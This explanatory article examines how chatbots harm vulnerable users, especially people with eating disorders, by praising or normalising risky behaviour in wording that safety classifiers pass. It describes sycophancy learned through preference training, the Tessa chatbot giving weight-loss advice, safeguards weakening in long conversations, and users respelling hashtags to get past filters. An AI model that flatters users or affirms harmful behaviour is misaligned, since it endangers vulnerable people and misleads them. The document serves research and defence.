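# Harm from chatbots that affirm or normalise risky behaviour, and why safety filters miss it

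## Validation, normalisation and safety filters

Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. A reply can be obviously harmful, for example if it gives instructions for hurting oneself. It can also do harm by approving of a risky act, or treating it as ordinary, in wording that no filter would flag. The richest clinical evidence on this problem comes from eating disorders, but it also arises with delusions, suicidal thinking and compulsive requests for reassurance.

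In an invented exchange, a user chatting about a busy week mentions skipping meals and feeling proud of it. Reply A says that this takes real discipline and that the user has every right to be proud. Reply B says that the pride comes through clearly, then asks what has been going on around meals and how the user has been feeling. A therapist would regard these replies as very different, even though both are warm and neither gives dieting advice, names an illness or contains a word that anyone would put on a list of banned terms.

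### Validation

In therapy, "validation" means telling someone that a feeling, belief or action makes sense. The everyday meaning is broader and can include praise. Validation is central to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment created by the American psychologist Marsha Linehan (1943–2026) that has helped people with chronic suicidal thoughts and borderline personality disorder. *The who and what of validation*, an experimental paper, describes DBT as a balance between validation and behavioural change, and notes that little research has tested why validation works.

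NHS Scotland tells clinicians that validation "does not necessarily imply approval" and gives an example. A man called Bill waits for a friend to phone. When the call doesn't come, he decides that the friend no longer likes him and copes with his anger by harming himself, which he has been trying to do less. His therapist first repeats the story back to check that she has it right, then tells him that anyone would feel let down if they thought a friend had snubbed them. When she asks how he knew that the friend meant it, Bill concedes that the friend may have lost his phone. She says she can see why he acted as he did, reminds him that he usually feels ashamed afterwards, and asks whether one of the skills he has been learning might have been worth trying first.

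Bill's therapist tells him that the harmful act makes sense, given that nothing else had worked for him in the past, but she does not endorse it. A common summary of the method, that the therapist validates the feeling and not the act, is nearly right but leaves out this kind of validation. Swales and Heard, in a chapter on the technique, draw the line by looking at goals: a harmful act can be valid as a way to reduce distress now and still fail the person's long-term goal of becoming more stable and in control.

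Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT*, a short guide for practitioners, advises against validating straight after a problem behaviour, because the validation could keep the behaviour going. It recommends that clinicians watch whether the behaviour then increases, decreases or stays the same. It also lists things that people mistake for validation, including agreeing with whatever the client says and justifying harmful behaviour.

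Reply A endorses the act at the moment the user reports it, so by these standards it is not validation. Reply B acknowledges the user's pride and leaves the skipping open to question. It is still a limited version of what Bill's therapist does, because she knows his history and will see him again, while a chatbot may have only what the user has typed.

### Normalisation

Normalising a behaviour means treating it as ordinary or expected. A chatbot can do this explicitly, or by answering as if nothing were wrong. If the user had asked for help planning the week and the chatbot had produced a timetable without meals, it would have normalised skipping meals without praising it.

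Normalising is a legitimate way to reduce shame in therapy. In the interview study *Clients' experiences of one-to-one low-intensity interventions for common mental health problems*, clients said it helped to learn that other people had similar problems, and they became less embarrassed about their own. Therapists who treat psychosis also use normalising. *Motive-oriented therapeutic relationship building for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* explains that hearing that many people have such experiences lets a patient feel less alone and less "crazy". The therapist responds to the fear or anger that comes with a delusion instead of arguing about whether it is true, so the patient no longer has to defend the belief or hide it.

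These therapists normalise having the problem, not the behaviour itself. The Palo Alto guide includes normalising among its levels of validation, but lists normalising a thought, feeling or behaviour "that is not normal" as a mistake. A chatbot could tell the user that many people feel proud when they manage to control their eating, and that the pride can make it hard to notice when something is wrong. Or it could say that lots of busy people skip meals. Both statements are true and kind, but only the second makes skipping meals seem unremarkable.

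Harmful normalisation long predates chatbots. Pro-eating-disorder communities, online groups that support members in keeping an eating disorder, have long presented the illness as a way of life. The same material now appears under friendlier labels. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, examined 250 TikTok posts with eating-disorder recovery hashtags and found pro-eating-disorder elements in half of them, such as weight comparisons and imagery favouring thinness. Earlier studies they review describe jokes that make symptoms seem relatable.

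Respectable culture also helps normalise disordered eating. Musolino, Warin and colleagues (2013), in *Healthy Anorexia*, describe young women with disordered eating who justified it in the language of public health, as watching their weight, exercising and eating well. *Embodiment as a Paradigm for Understanding and Treating SE-AN*, which draws on interviews with women who had eating disorders, adds that behaviour a clinician might call disordered can pass in a gym for admirable fitness and control. Reply A's praise for discipline would be ordinary there, which is a large part of why software has trouble with it.

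### Eating disorders, and why people do not mention them

Eating disorders are serious illnesses that severely disturb how a person eats. *Eating Disorders*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Mental Health, says that nobody chooses them, that they can threaten life, and that people can recover with treatment. The World Health Organization's current classification includes three main kinds: anorexia nervosa, in which people restrict food and fear gaining weight; bulimia nervosa, in which they binge and then try to undo the eating; and binge-eating disorder, in which they binge but don't regularly try to undo it. Appearance is a poor guide to whether someone has an eating disorder, since doctors can now diagnose anorexia in a person who is not underweight (Birch, Downs and Ayton, 2026, *Modernising the Mental State Examination*).

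Birch and colleagues also explain why patients so often stay silent. Anorexia in particular is frequently ego-syntonic, meaning that the person feels it is part of who they are, not a symptom. Downs, who has had an eating disorder, recalls that his behaviour felt "entirely logical" and that he sometimes took the severe physical effects of the illness as a mark of success. The pride in the invented message might therefore be a dieter's ordinary satisfaction or a sign of the illness.

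*The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews research on what patients value in the disorder. A Norwegian team interviewed 18 women, of whom nine described a sense of inner strength and mastery and eight said that anorexia made them feel worthy of compliments. The review adds that praise from other people for appearance or dieting may reinforce that confidence. Reply A is this kind of praise. The interviews concerned praise from people and cannot show that it made anyone more ill, but they do give a reason to worry about such praise.

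The term "ego-syntonic" can mislead if one takes it to mean that patients are contented. In another study in the same review, patients wrote two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and one as an enemy. In the enemy letters, they described false promises, lost friendships and exhaustion from thinking about food. *'Terminal anorexia'*, written by someone who has lived with the illness, rejects the idea that anyone can experience something so distressing as harmonious. Not everyone who avoids treatment wants to stay ill, either. In *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, a survey of people who had never had treatment, 11 responses, about a fifth, gave reasons related to wanting to stay ill. Most patients seem to have mixed feelings about their illness, which reply B's question can draw on.

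Many people with eating disorders do not recognise that they are ill, or do not think their illness deserves help. Abbate-Daga, Delsedime and colleagues (2013), in *Psychosomatic syndromes and anorexia nervosa*, found illness denial in 63% of 108 patients hospitalised for anorexia. Stadler, Moessner and colleagues (2025), in *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help*, screened 9,796 young people through German schools. Of the 1,273 with substantial symptoms, 77.3% had never sought formal help for any mental health problem. In earlier work they cite, the barriers people reported most often were stigma and shame.

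*Early intervention for eating disorders* (Mills, Hyam and Schmidt, 2024) puts the usual gap between the start of the illness and first treatment at about 2.5 years for anorexia, 4.4 for bulimia and six for binge-eating disorder. When researchers asked 80 patients in an Australian early-treatment programme what had kept them from seeking help, the most common answer was that they believed the problem was "not bad enough".

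Users usually don't tell a chatbot about a diagnosis, but it may see implicit cues of vulnerability in how they write, such as pride about skipping a meal where one might expect hunger or worry. One cue is weak evidence, since many people without an eating disorder are pleased to have skipped lunch. In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author, Beaver, argue that validation helps with some problems but too often accelerates eating disorders. Their article is a commentary, not a trial, but it shows why clinicians are uneasy about a warm, always-available chatbot that cannot tell which users its validation might harm.

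### What stands between a user and a harmful reply

The simplest safeguard is a keyword filter, a rule that blocks or flags text containing listed words or phrases, regardless of the sentence around them. People get past such lists by misspelling words, so when Griffiths and colleagues sorted TikTok hashtags, they used software that also caught near-matches, then checked the results by hand. In the invented exchange, the filter can fail without any misspelling. A list that included "skipping meals" might flag the user's message, along with many from people who were just too busy to eat, but it would match nothing in reply A.

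A safety classifier is a model trained to score text against defined categories of harm and flag text that scores above a threshold. Companies can run one on the input (the user's message), the output (the chatbot's reply, before the user sees it), or both. A classifier can detect meaning that a word list misses, but only within the categories its developers defined and the text it receives, which may be one message or a longer part of the conversation.

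According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. When one flags possible harm, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. In December 2025 Anthropic described another classifier, for suicide and self-harm, which scans active conversations and shows a banner with sources of human help. It looks for signs such as possible suicidal thoughts, which a cheerful remark about missed meals does not resemble.

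OpenAI (2025) likewise describes real-time classifiers for text, images and audio. Word lists and other blocklists are still used, as one tool among several. The company's policies forbid promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but careful people could disagree about whether reply A "promotes" an eating disorder.

The layer behind the classifiers is the model's own trained behaviour, which determines its reply, normally based on the whole conversation so far. Anthropic shapes this behaviour with standing instructions that the model receives before each chat, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers. People's stated preferences partly define what counts as appropriate, and critics suspect that this also teaches models to agree. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports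 that the resulting changes cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. The company also routes some sensitive chats to models it considers safer.

Today's chatbots do not depend on keywords, so showing that keyword filters fail tells us little about them. The open question is what the safety layers still miss when all of them are running.

Chatbot companies themselves acknowledge that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that a model might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards. It added that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in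 only 86% of longer conversations on those subjects. The single-message and conversation tests used different scenarios, so length alone may not explain the gap, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement on community safety, that a message can look harmless on its own while the pattern across a conversation is worrying. By May 2026 it was giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, and it reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries should help when earlier messages contained a warning sign, but they do less for the invented user if every message so far has been as mild as the one about meals.

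A longer memory also cannot help if the model has all the context and praises the user anyway. In a harder test, Anthropic had newer models take over real conversations that older ones had begun. Where users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. A second set of conversations was meant to test whether a model could recover from sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), and there Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic had not selected this set for bad replies, so some of the conversations may have needed little correction. The company still saw "significant room for improvement" and thought the low score reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

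People who study the problem disagree about where the harm in reply A lies. Some blame its content, which encourages disordered eating in words that current filters do not cover, and think better filters could catch it. Others blame training that teaches models to please people, and expect such models to keep praising users whatever the filters do. Others think the harm depends on who receives the reply, since the same compliment may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another whose illness it could worsen. Some think suppressing affirmation is the greater danger, because a person who is already ashamed may stop talking to any person or chatbot that responds with caution instead of warmth.

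## The case for better filters

People who favour better filters argue that the fault in reply A is in its text. The reply congratulates someone for not eating, and a careful person can write a rule against praising users for skipping meals. If today's filters let the reply through, either nobody has written that rule or nobody has trained the software on it, and developers can fix either problem.

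Rules about content have practical advantages over a model's own judgement. A company can publish a rule, so outsiders can object to the wording. Software can apply it to every reply before the user reads it. Anyone with access to the software can test it on examples, count the mistakes, and repeat the test after each update. The rule also treats everybody alike, which matters because most of the young people with substantial symptoms in the German school study had never sought help. A rule about replies would protect them without their having to tell a chatbot anything.

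The strictest content rule lets a chatbot send only replies that experts have approved. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) describes how Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, moved away from that rule. Tessa ran for more than a year, at first to good feedback. According to the association, Tessa was meant to choose from a limited set of prewritten replies, but the company supplying the technology switched it to a generative model without telling the association. Tessa began giving weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders, and the association shut it down in 2023.

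Supporters of filters can fairly cite Tessa, since by that account the trouble came after the vetting stopped. But a general-purpose chatbot can't rely on prewritten replies, so its makers need software that can judge sentences nobody has approved in advance. The earliest attempts to do that for eating disorders, on social media, went badly.

### What happened when Instagram restricted hashtags

In February 2012 a Huffington Post article exposed a network of Tumblr blogs that glorified extreme thinness. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had all announced plans to reduce pro-eating-disorder content. Instagram used a simple keyword filter that stopped returning results for certain hashtags, the labels users attach to posts so that others can find them.

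Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the results in 2016. According to Winecoff and Klyman's summary of the study, users quickly respelled the restricted tags so that people could still find the posts, and the spellings grew more complex over time. People who adopted them kept their access to harmful material and showed more participation and endorsement. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

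A year later, several of the same researchers analysed over two million Instagram posts and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*). They point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Restricting a tag may therefore have helped to unite members as well as hindering them.

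The full title of the university's article says that banning words "makes it worse", which this evidence can't establish. The people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed members already, so they might have posted more and darker material under any policy. There is no unrestricted version of Instagram to compare. The studies do show that a word list fails against people who want to find one another. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help, or having the search box offer recovery-related terms.

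Supporters of filters argue that checking a chatbot's ordinary replies is easier than what Instagram tried to do. On Instagram, the person posting and the person searching both had a reason to get around the list. When a chatbot produces reply A, nobody is trying to get it past a filter. The reply is in ordinary spelling, and the company can check it before it reaches the user. Users can still disguise their own messages or ask a chatbot to answer in code.

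### Moderating communities

Platforms can also act on whole communities. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared eating-disorder discussions on three platforms with different policies. TikTok sent people who searched for pro-anorexia content to mental health resources. Reddit, which relies heavily on volunteer moderators, had banned its pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018. Twitter, now X, had rules against glorifying self-harm but enforced them loosely.

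The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets, 14,816 TikTok videos and about 396,000 Reddit posts and comments. For Twitter, they mapped who retweeted whom and identified clusters of users who mostly shared one another's posts. The pro-anorexia clusters had few outside links. For Reddit, they mapped which forums mentioned which others and found that eating-disorder forums were well connected to forums on fitness, dieting and mental health. They could not build a similar map of TikTok users, but eating-disorder hashtags there tended to appear alongside tags about recovery and body acceptance. On Twitter, explicitly pro-anorexia tags clustered with tags that glorified self-harm.

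Lerman and colleagues conclude that weak moderation lets echo chambers form, where members get emotional support but see little that favours recovery. They also conclude that good moderation can prevent this without removing that support, since people on all three platforms vented and received warm answers.

The comparison has limits. Reddit is organised around forums and Twitter around individual accounts, so the communities might have differed even under identical rules. The TikTok result is also partly circular, because researchers who search for tags that a platform suppresses will find fewer of them. The study has no measurements from before and after a policy change, and its authors acknowledge that they have no evidence that joining these conversations made anyone ill or more ill.

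The researchers also wanted to measure how much harmful content each community produced, but they judged this too dependent on context. They measured toxicity instead, using a model that scores text for rudeness, threats and insults. It flagged some posts that attacked pro-anorexia content, because they contained swearing. Replies inside the pro-anorexia communities expressed more joy and love than the posts they answered. Software that looks for hostility, including a chatbot's filter, will flag an angry critic and pass an affectionate message that encourages someone to starve. A supporter of filters would say that the researchers' model detected the wrong category, and that somebody should build a model that detects the right one.

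### How developers make a classifier

To build a safety classifier, developers first write a definition of each category of harm. They then collect example messages and replies, which people or other models label as inside or outside each category. The developers train a model to match these labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then score new text in each category. Finally, the developers choose how high a score must be for the classifier to flag the text.

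Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta released for anyone to use, is a typical safety filter. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, explains that Meta built the first version by further training Llama 2, one of its general language models. Llama Guard checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply against a fixed list of risks and gives a yes-or-no decision on each.

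OpenAI offers developers a similar tool for free. The tool gives text a score from 0 to 1 for each category, which OpenAI says represents the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. The score does not estimate how much harm the text would do, so a mild but clear case can score higher than a dangerous but ambiguous one. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model.

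Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful replies but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies about food, of which 200 praise risky behaviour. With a high threshold, the classifier catches 100 of the 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100 replies, so half of its flags are correct. With a lower threshold, it catches 180 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or nearly 2,000 replies, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. These figures are invented, but whenever harmful replies are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce most of the flags.

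Moving the threshold cannot fix a bad definition. If the definition leaves out praise for dieting, labellers who follow it will mark reply A as safe, and training will lower the scores of similar replies. A classifier that learned this definition perfectly would pass reply A every time. If the developers tested it on examples labelled under the same definition, they would find no errors.

### What the definitions cover

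MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, publishes standard tests of AI safety. Its first, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), put eating disorders under suicide and self-harm and covered replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm". Winecoff and Klyman object that it excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. The dieting exclusion was slightly narrower than that, applying only to disordered eating that does not result in serious harm, such as "fad" diets. But a person labelling a single reply usually cannot know whether serious harm will follow.

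MLCommons considered affirmation from the start. Its list of typical unsafe replies includes "harmful encouragement", such as telling someone who announces a harmful plan that you hope they do a good job, and "failure to challenge", such as calling the plan interesting and asking to hear more. Reply A would be harmful encouragement if skipping meals counted as a harmful activity. Reply B might come close to a failure to challenge, although a therapist would much prefer it. The test used only single messages whose danger was clear without context, so it would not have included a passing remark about missed meals.

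The consortium's current benchmark, AILuminate, lists disordered eating as an example of intentional self-harm, but permits replies that encourage an activity "for which self-harm is not the desired result". A user who is proud of skipping lunch does not desire harm, and a seriously ill user may not either, because anorexia is ego-syntonic. Under the guidance, labellers should also treat truly ambiguous replies as harmless. Health advice falls under a separate category, where even inaccurate advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, so Tessa's weight-loss advice could have passed with a line suggesting a doctor. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* notes that version 1.1 tests only single exchanges and excludes hazards that need a longer context.

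Other organisations draw the boundary differently. OpenAI's moderation tool has one category for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, another for speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and another for instructions. All three categories name eating disorders alongside suicide and cutting. *Opir* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, gives eating disorders their own subcategory with six finer labels, most of which name explicit acts or material. KORA, a child-safety benchmark that more than 30 experts helped develop, goes further by covering content that "promotes, normalizes, or inadequately responds to" eating disorders and other harmful body-related behaviour.

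The table applies each definition to reply A. The last column is an interpretation of the wording, and the software itself might behave differently.

| Definition | What it covers | Place of eating disorders | Reply A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, AILuminate | Replies that enable, encourage or endorse intentional self-harm | "Disordered eating" is a listed example | Probably acceptable, since the user does not seek harm |
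| OpenAI moderation | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, plus intent and instructions | Named in all three categories | Depends on whether skipping meals counts as an eating disorder |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Replies that enable, encourage or endorse intentional self-harm | Not named in the short definition | Probably acceptable |
| *Opir* | Finer labels, mostly for explicit acts or material | Separate subcategory | Probably acceptable unless the act is extreme |
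| KORA | Content that promotes, normalises or inadequately responds to the behaviour | Named in the category's title | Probably a violation |

KORA's wording is the best evidence that developers can define this kind of harm. "Normalizes" would cover the weekly timetable without meals, and "inadequately responds to" could cover a reply that ignores the remark. But KORA is a test for models that talk to children, and a good definition does not guarantee that software can apply it. Detectors' accuracy has to be tested separately.

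The focus of existing safety categories helps explain why the gap has lasted. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, coded the 174 categories in 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. They found that 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and only 15 the user's state or the effect on the user. Most of the other 30 had no published definition.

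Their main concern is children who mention abuse in passing, for which they found no category anywhere. They also report that OpenAI's self-harm category is the only one in a classifier in live use that covers the user's own safety. This seems slightly too strong, since the definition for NVIDIA's Aegis classifier in their appendix also includes expressions of self-harm intent.

Focusing on output is less of a problem for reply A than in the case of an abused child, because the chatbot itself wrote what needs to be caught. Supporters of filters can also use the audit's central argument that nobody can measure or improve how systems handle a problem until somebody has named it as a category.

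### A definition in law

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 defines a category of "primary priority content" that includes pornography, content that promotes suicide, and content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for an eating disorder" or for behaviours associated with one. Platforms must make sure that children do not encounter eating-disorder content, and Beat, a British eating-disorder charity that worked to strengthen the law, says the largest platforms must also give adults tools to filter it out. Beat wanted the law because such content can worsen an existing eating disorder or help to cause one in someone who is vulnerable.

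The phrase about associated behaviours makes the Act broader than most of the definitions in the table. Nobody has to show that the reader is ill or that anyone intended self-harm. Skipping meals is a behaviour associated with eating disorders, so a post with the same content as reply A could plausibly count as encouraging it. The timetable without meals is harder to fit under the statutory definition, because it presents the behaviour as ordinary without encouraging or promoting it, and the definition does not mention normalising.

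Parliament left the borderline cases to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Section 53 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom to publish examples of content that it does and does not consider harmful to children. Its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* has a section of examples on eating disorders, meant to help companies make these judgements. People used the public consultation to argue about wording, and one response asked Ofcom to count advice on concealing symptoms as a form of instruction. People can't easily argue this way about a chatbot's trained habits, because nobody has written them down.

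Ofcom has partly addressed material that does harm by repetition. Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* identifies two kinds of harmful content that the Act does not list: content that stigmatises body types or physical features, and content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom included them particularly because of the effect of encountering such material in high volumes. This shows that a regulator can write a rule for content that might seem minor in a single post. These categories would not cover reply A, which does not stigmatise anyone's body.

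Enforcement has focused on cruder material. In July 2025 Ofcom announced a programme to examine how services use age checks to keep children from content promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to MLex's *Platforms face new UK enforcement for suicide, self-harm, eating disorders content* (2025), the regulator had found "small but risky services" whose main purpose was to host or spread harmful content.

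The Act is also hard to apply to chatbots for a more basic reason. As passed in 2023, it put these duties on search services and on services where users encounter one another's content. A private conversation between one person and a model does not fit neatly into either group. Supporters of filters would answer that the definition is the hard part, and that once lawmakers have it, they can extend it to new kinds of service.

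### Finer categories and clinicians' labels

The main criticism of existing filters comes from Winecoff and Klyman, who argue that the filters overlook subtle cues a clinician would consider significant. They add that a test that folds eating disorders into a general self-harm category can't show how well the safeguards work for eating disorders. Supporters of filters can accept both points and treat them as problems to fix. If the categories are too coarse, specialists should write finer ones, and if the labels miss what clinicians notice, clinicians should do the labelling.

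Some of that work is under way. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the risks they described into seven categories. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) turned those categories into scoring guides with several levels of harm. To check the guides, a specialist in eating disorders independently scored three models' answers to 30 questions.

The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of scores agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was lowest, at 0.54, for narrow or biased views of eating disorders. It was 0.62 for helping people conceal symptoms and 0.75 for images or text that glorify thinness. It was higher for the other four categories, including encouraging disordered behaviour, the category reply A belongs to. The check was small, with one specialist and 30 questions, and the questions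 may have produced clearer cases than a cheerful remark about a busy week. Still, the result suggests that encouragement is specific enough to score consistently.

According to its *Robust Assessment Standard* page, MLCommons has also chosen Brainstorm Solutions to evaluate replies in the suicide and self-harm category. The company came out of a laboratory at Stanford's medical school and specialises in clinical psychiatry. If the existing definition permits reply A, clinicians who label replies under it would still have to accept that reply, so their labels will help most if they can also change the categories.

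Finer categories do not eliminate false alarms, and overly broad moderation on social media has taken down posts that people wrote to support their own recovery. Egal and Taskin argue that even a system that correctly recognises a child's disclosure may suppress it, because every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse.

However, a company can do more with a flag than block a reply. OpenAI's guidance to developers suggests using scores to send material for human review, and Anthropic already uses flags to steer some of Claude's answers. A company could set a low threshold and have the model rewrite whatever the classifier flags. In the invented example above, the model would then rewrite nearly 2,000 harmless replies in order to catch 180 harmful ones. If the rewriting worked, a user who had simply been too busy for lunch would get reply B instead of reply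 A, and would lose only a compliment.

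## The case that training for approval is the cause

Having a model rewrite flagged replies helps only if the rewrite is better than the original. Critics of filters doubt that it would be. They argue that the model acquired a general tendency to agree with users in training, that this tendency produced reply A, and that it would shape the rewrite too.

The argument is stronger for long conversations. Suppose a user mentions, over several weeks, turning down a dinner invitation, giving up desserts and getting up early to exercise. The chatbot calls the first choice understandable, the second sensible and the third impressive. Each reply would suit many people, but the problem is that the chatbot never disagrees. A filter strict enough to block all three replies would also block a lot of ordinary kind replies.

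*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A simulated user starts undecided about a claim and voices an opinion in each round of conversation. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion the user just voiced. The user then updates their belief by the standard rules of probability, wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

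In 100-round conversations, some simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false, and this happened more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made these false beliefs less common but did not prevent them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. A filter that checked each message for accuracy would have passed everything the restricted chatbot said.

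The users were simulated and had a single yes-or-no question, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it affects people. It also doesn't prove that every filter would fail. A classifier that read the whole conversation might notice how one-sided it was, but it would have to consider what the chatbot had left out of its replies.

### How preference training works

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

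RLHF starts by turning the judgements into scores. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often people choose one reply over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two replies have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If raters choose reply A over reply B 60% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

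The developers then adjust the chatbot to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Without the penalty, training can lead a model to produce strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the probabilities move further to increase reward.

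This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to work out when training increases agreement. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two possible replies, this gives:

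new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With a gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. A model that began at 50/50 between the two replies therefore ends at odds of 58 to 1 and affirms the user about 98% of the time, although only a modest majority of raters preferred that reply. The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| Raters who choose reply A | β | Reply A before training | Reply A after training |
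|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 5% | 75% |
| 51% | 0.1 | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 50% | 2% |

The last row shows that preference training does not inherently favour agreement. If raters leaned towards reply B by the same margin, the training would almost eliminate reply A. Real training is more complicated, because a chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible replies, developers combine several kinds of reward, and the process stops short of the exact solution.

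### Whether raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first detailed account of how preference data rewards agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and used GPT-4 to label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the human rater had chosen.

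Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. Any one feature changed the chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, but under the two-reply formula with β = 0.1, a 56% preference is enough to raise a model's chance of giving the preferred reply from 50% to about 92%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot. They wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores the model gave different answers. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of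 the time. A well-written reply B may therefore be able to compete with reply A.

Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers instead generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in more recent reward models. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

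On most of these factual questions, the reward favoured correcting the user, which is evidence against the claim that training for approval always produces agreement. But a rater who knows the facts can mark down a false answer, and reply A makes no factual claim to check. Training for approval could encourage agreement more strongly when the only question is whether the user deserves praise.

### From facts to people

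Early research on sycophancy mostly measured whether a model would endorse a false statement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to personal advice, which often has no correct answer. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can preserve face by affirming what the user has done, or by avoiding any correction that would feel like an imposition.

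One form they measured is accepting the user's framing. In their example, a longboarder asked how to become more fearless after bad falls and near misses with cars. A human adviser replied that the fear was normal and worth listening to. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. Its answer treated the fear as the problem, though nothing in it was false or especially flattering.

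Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe social sycophancy as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. They point out that a model can even do this by disagreeing, for example by telling a user who says "I think I did something wrong" that they didn't. They also note that if a user states a view and asks what to do next, a model that gives tips without questioning the view implicitly affirms it. The weekly timetable without meals would be implicit affirmation.

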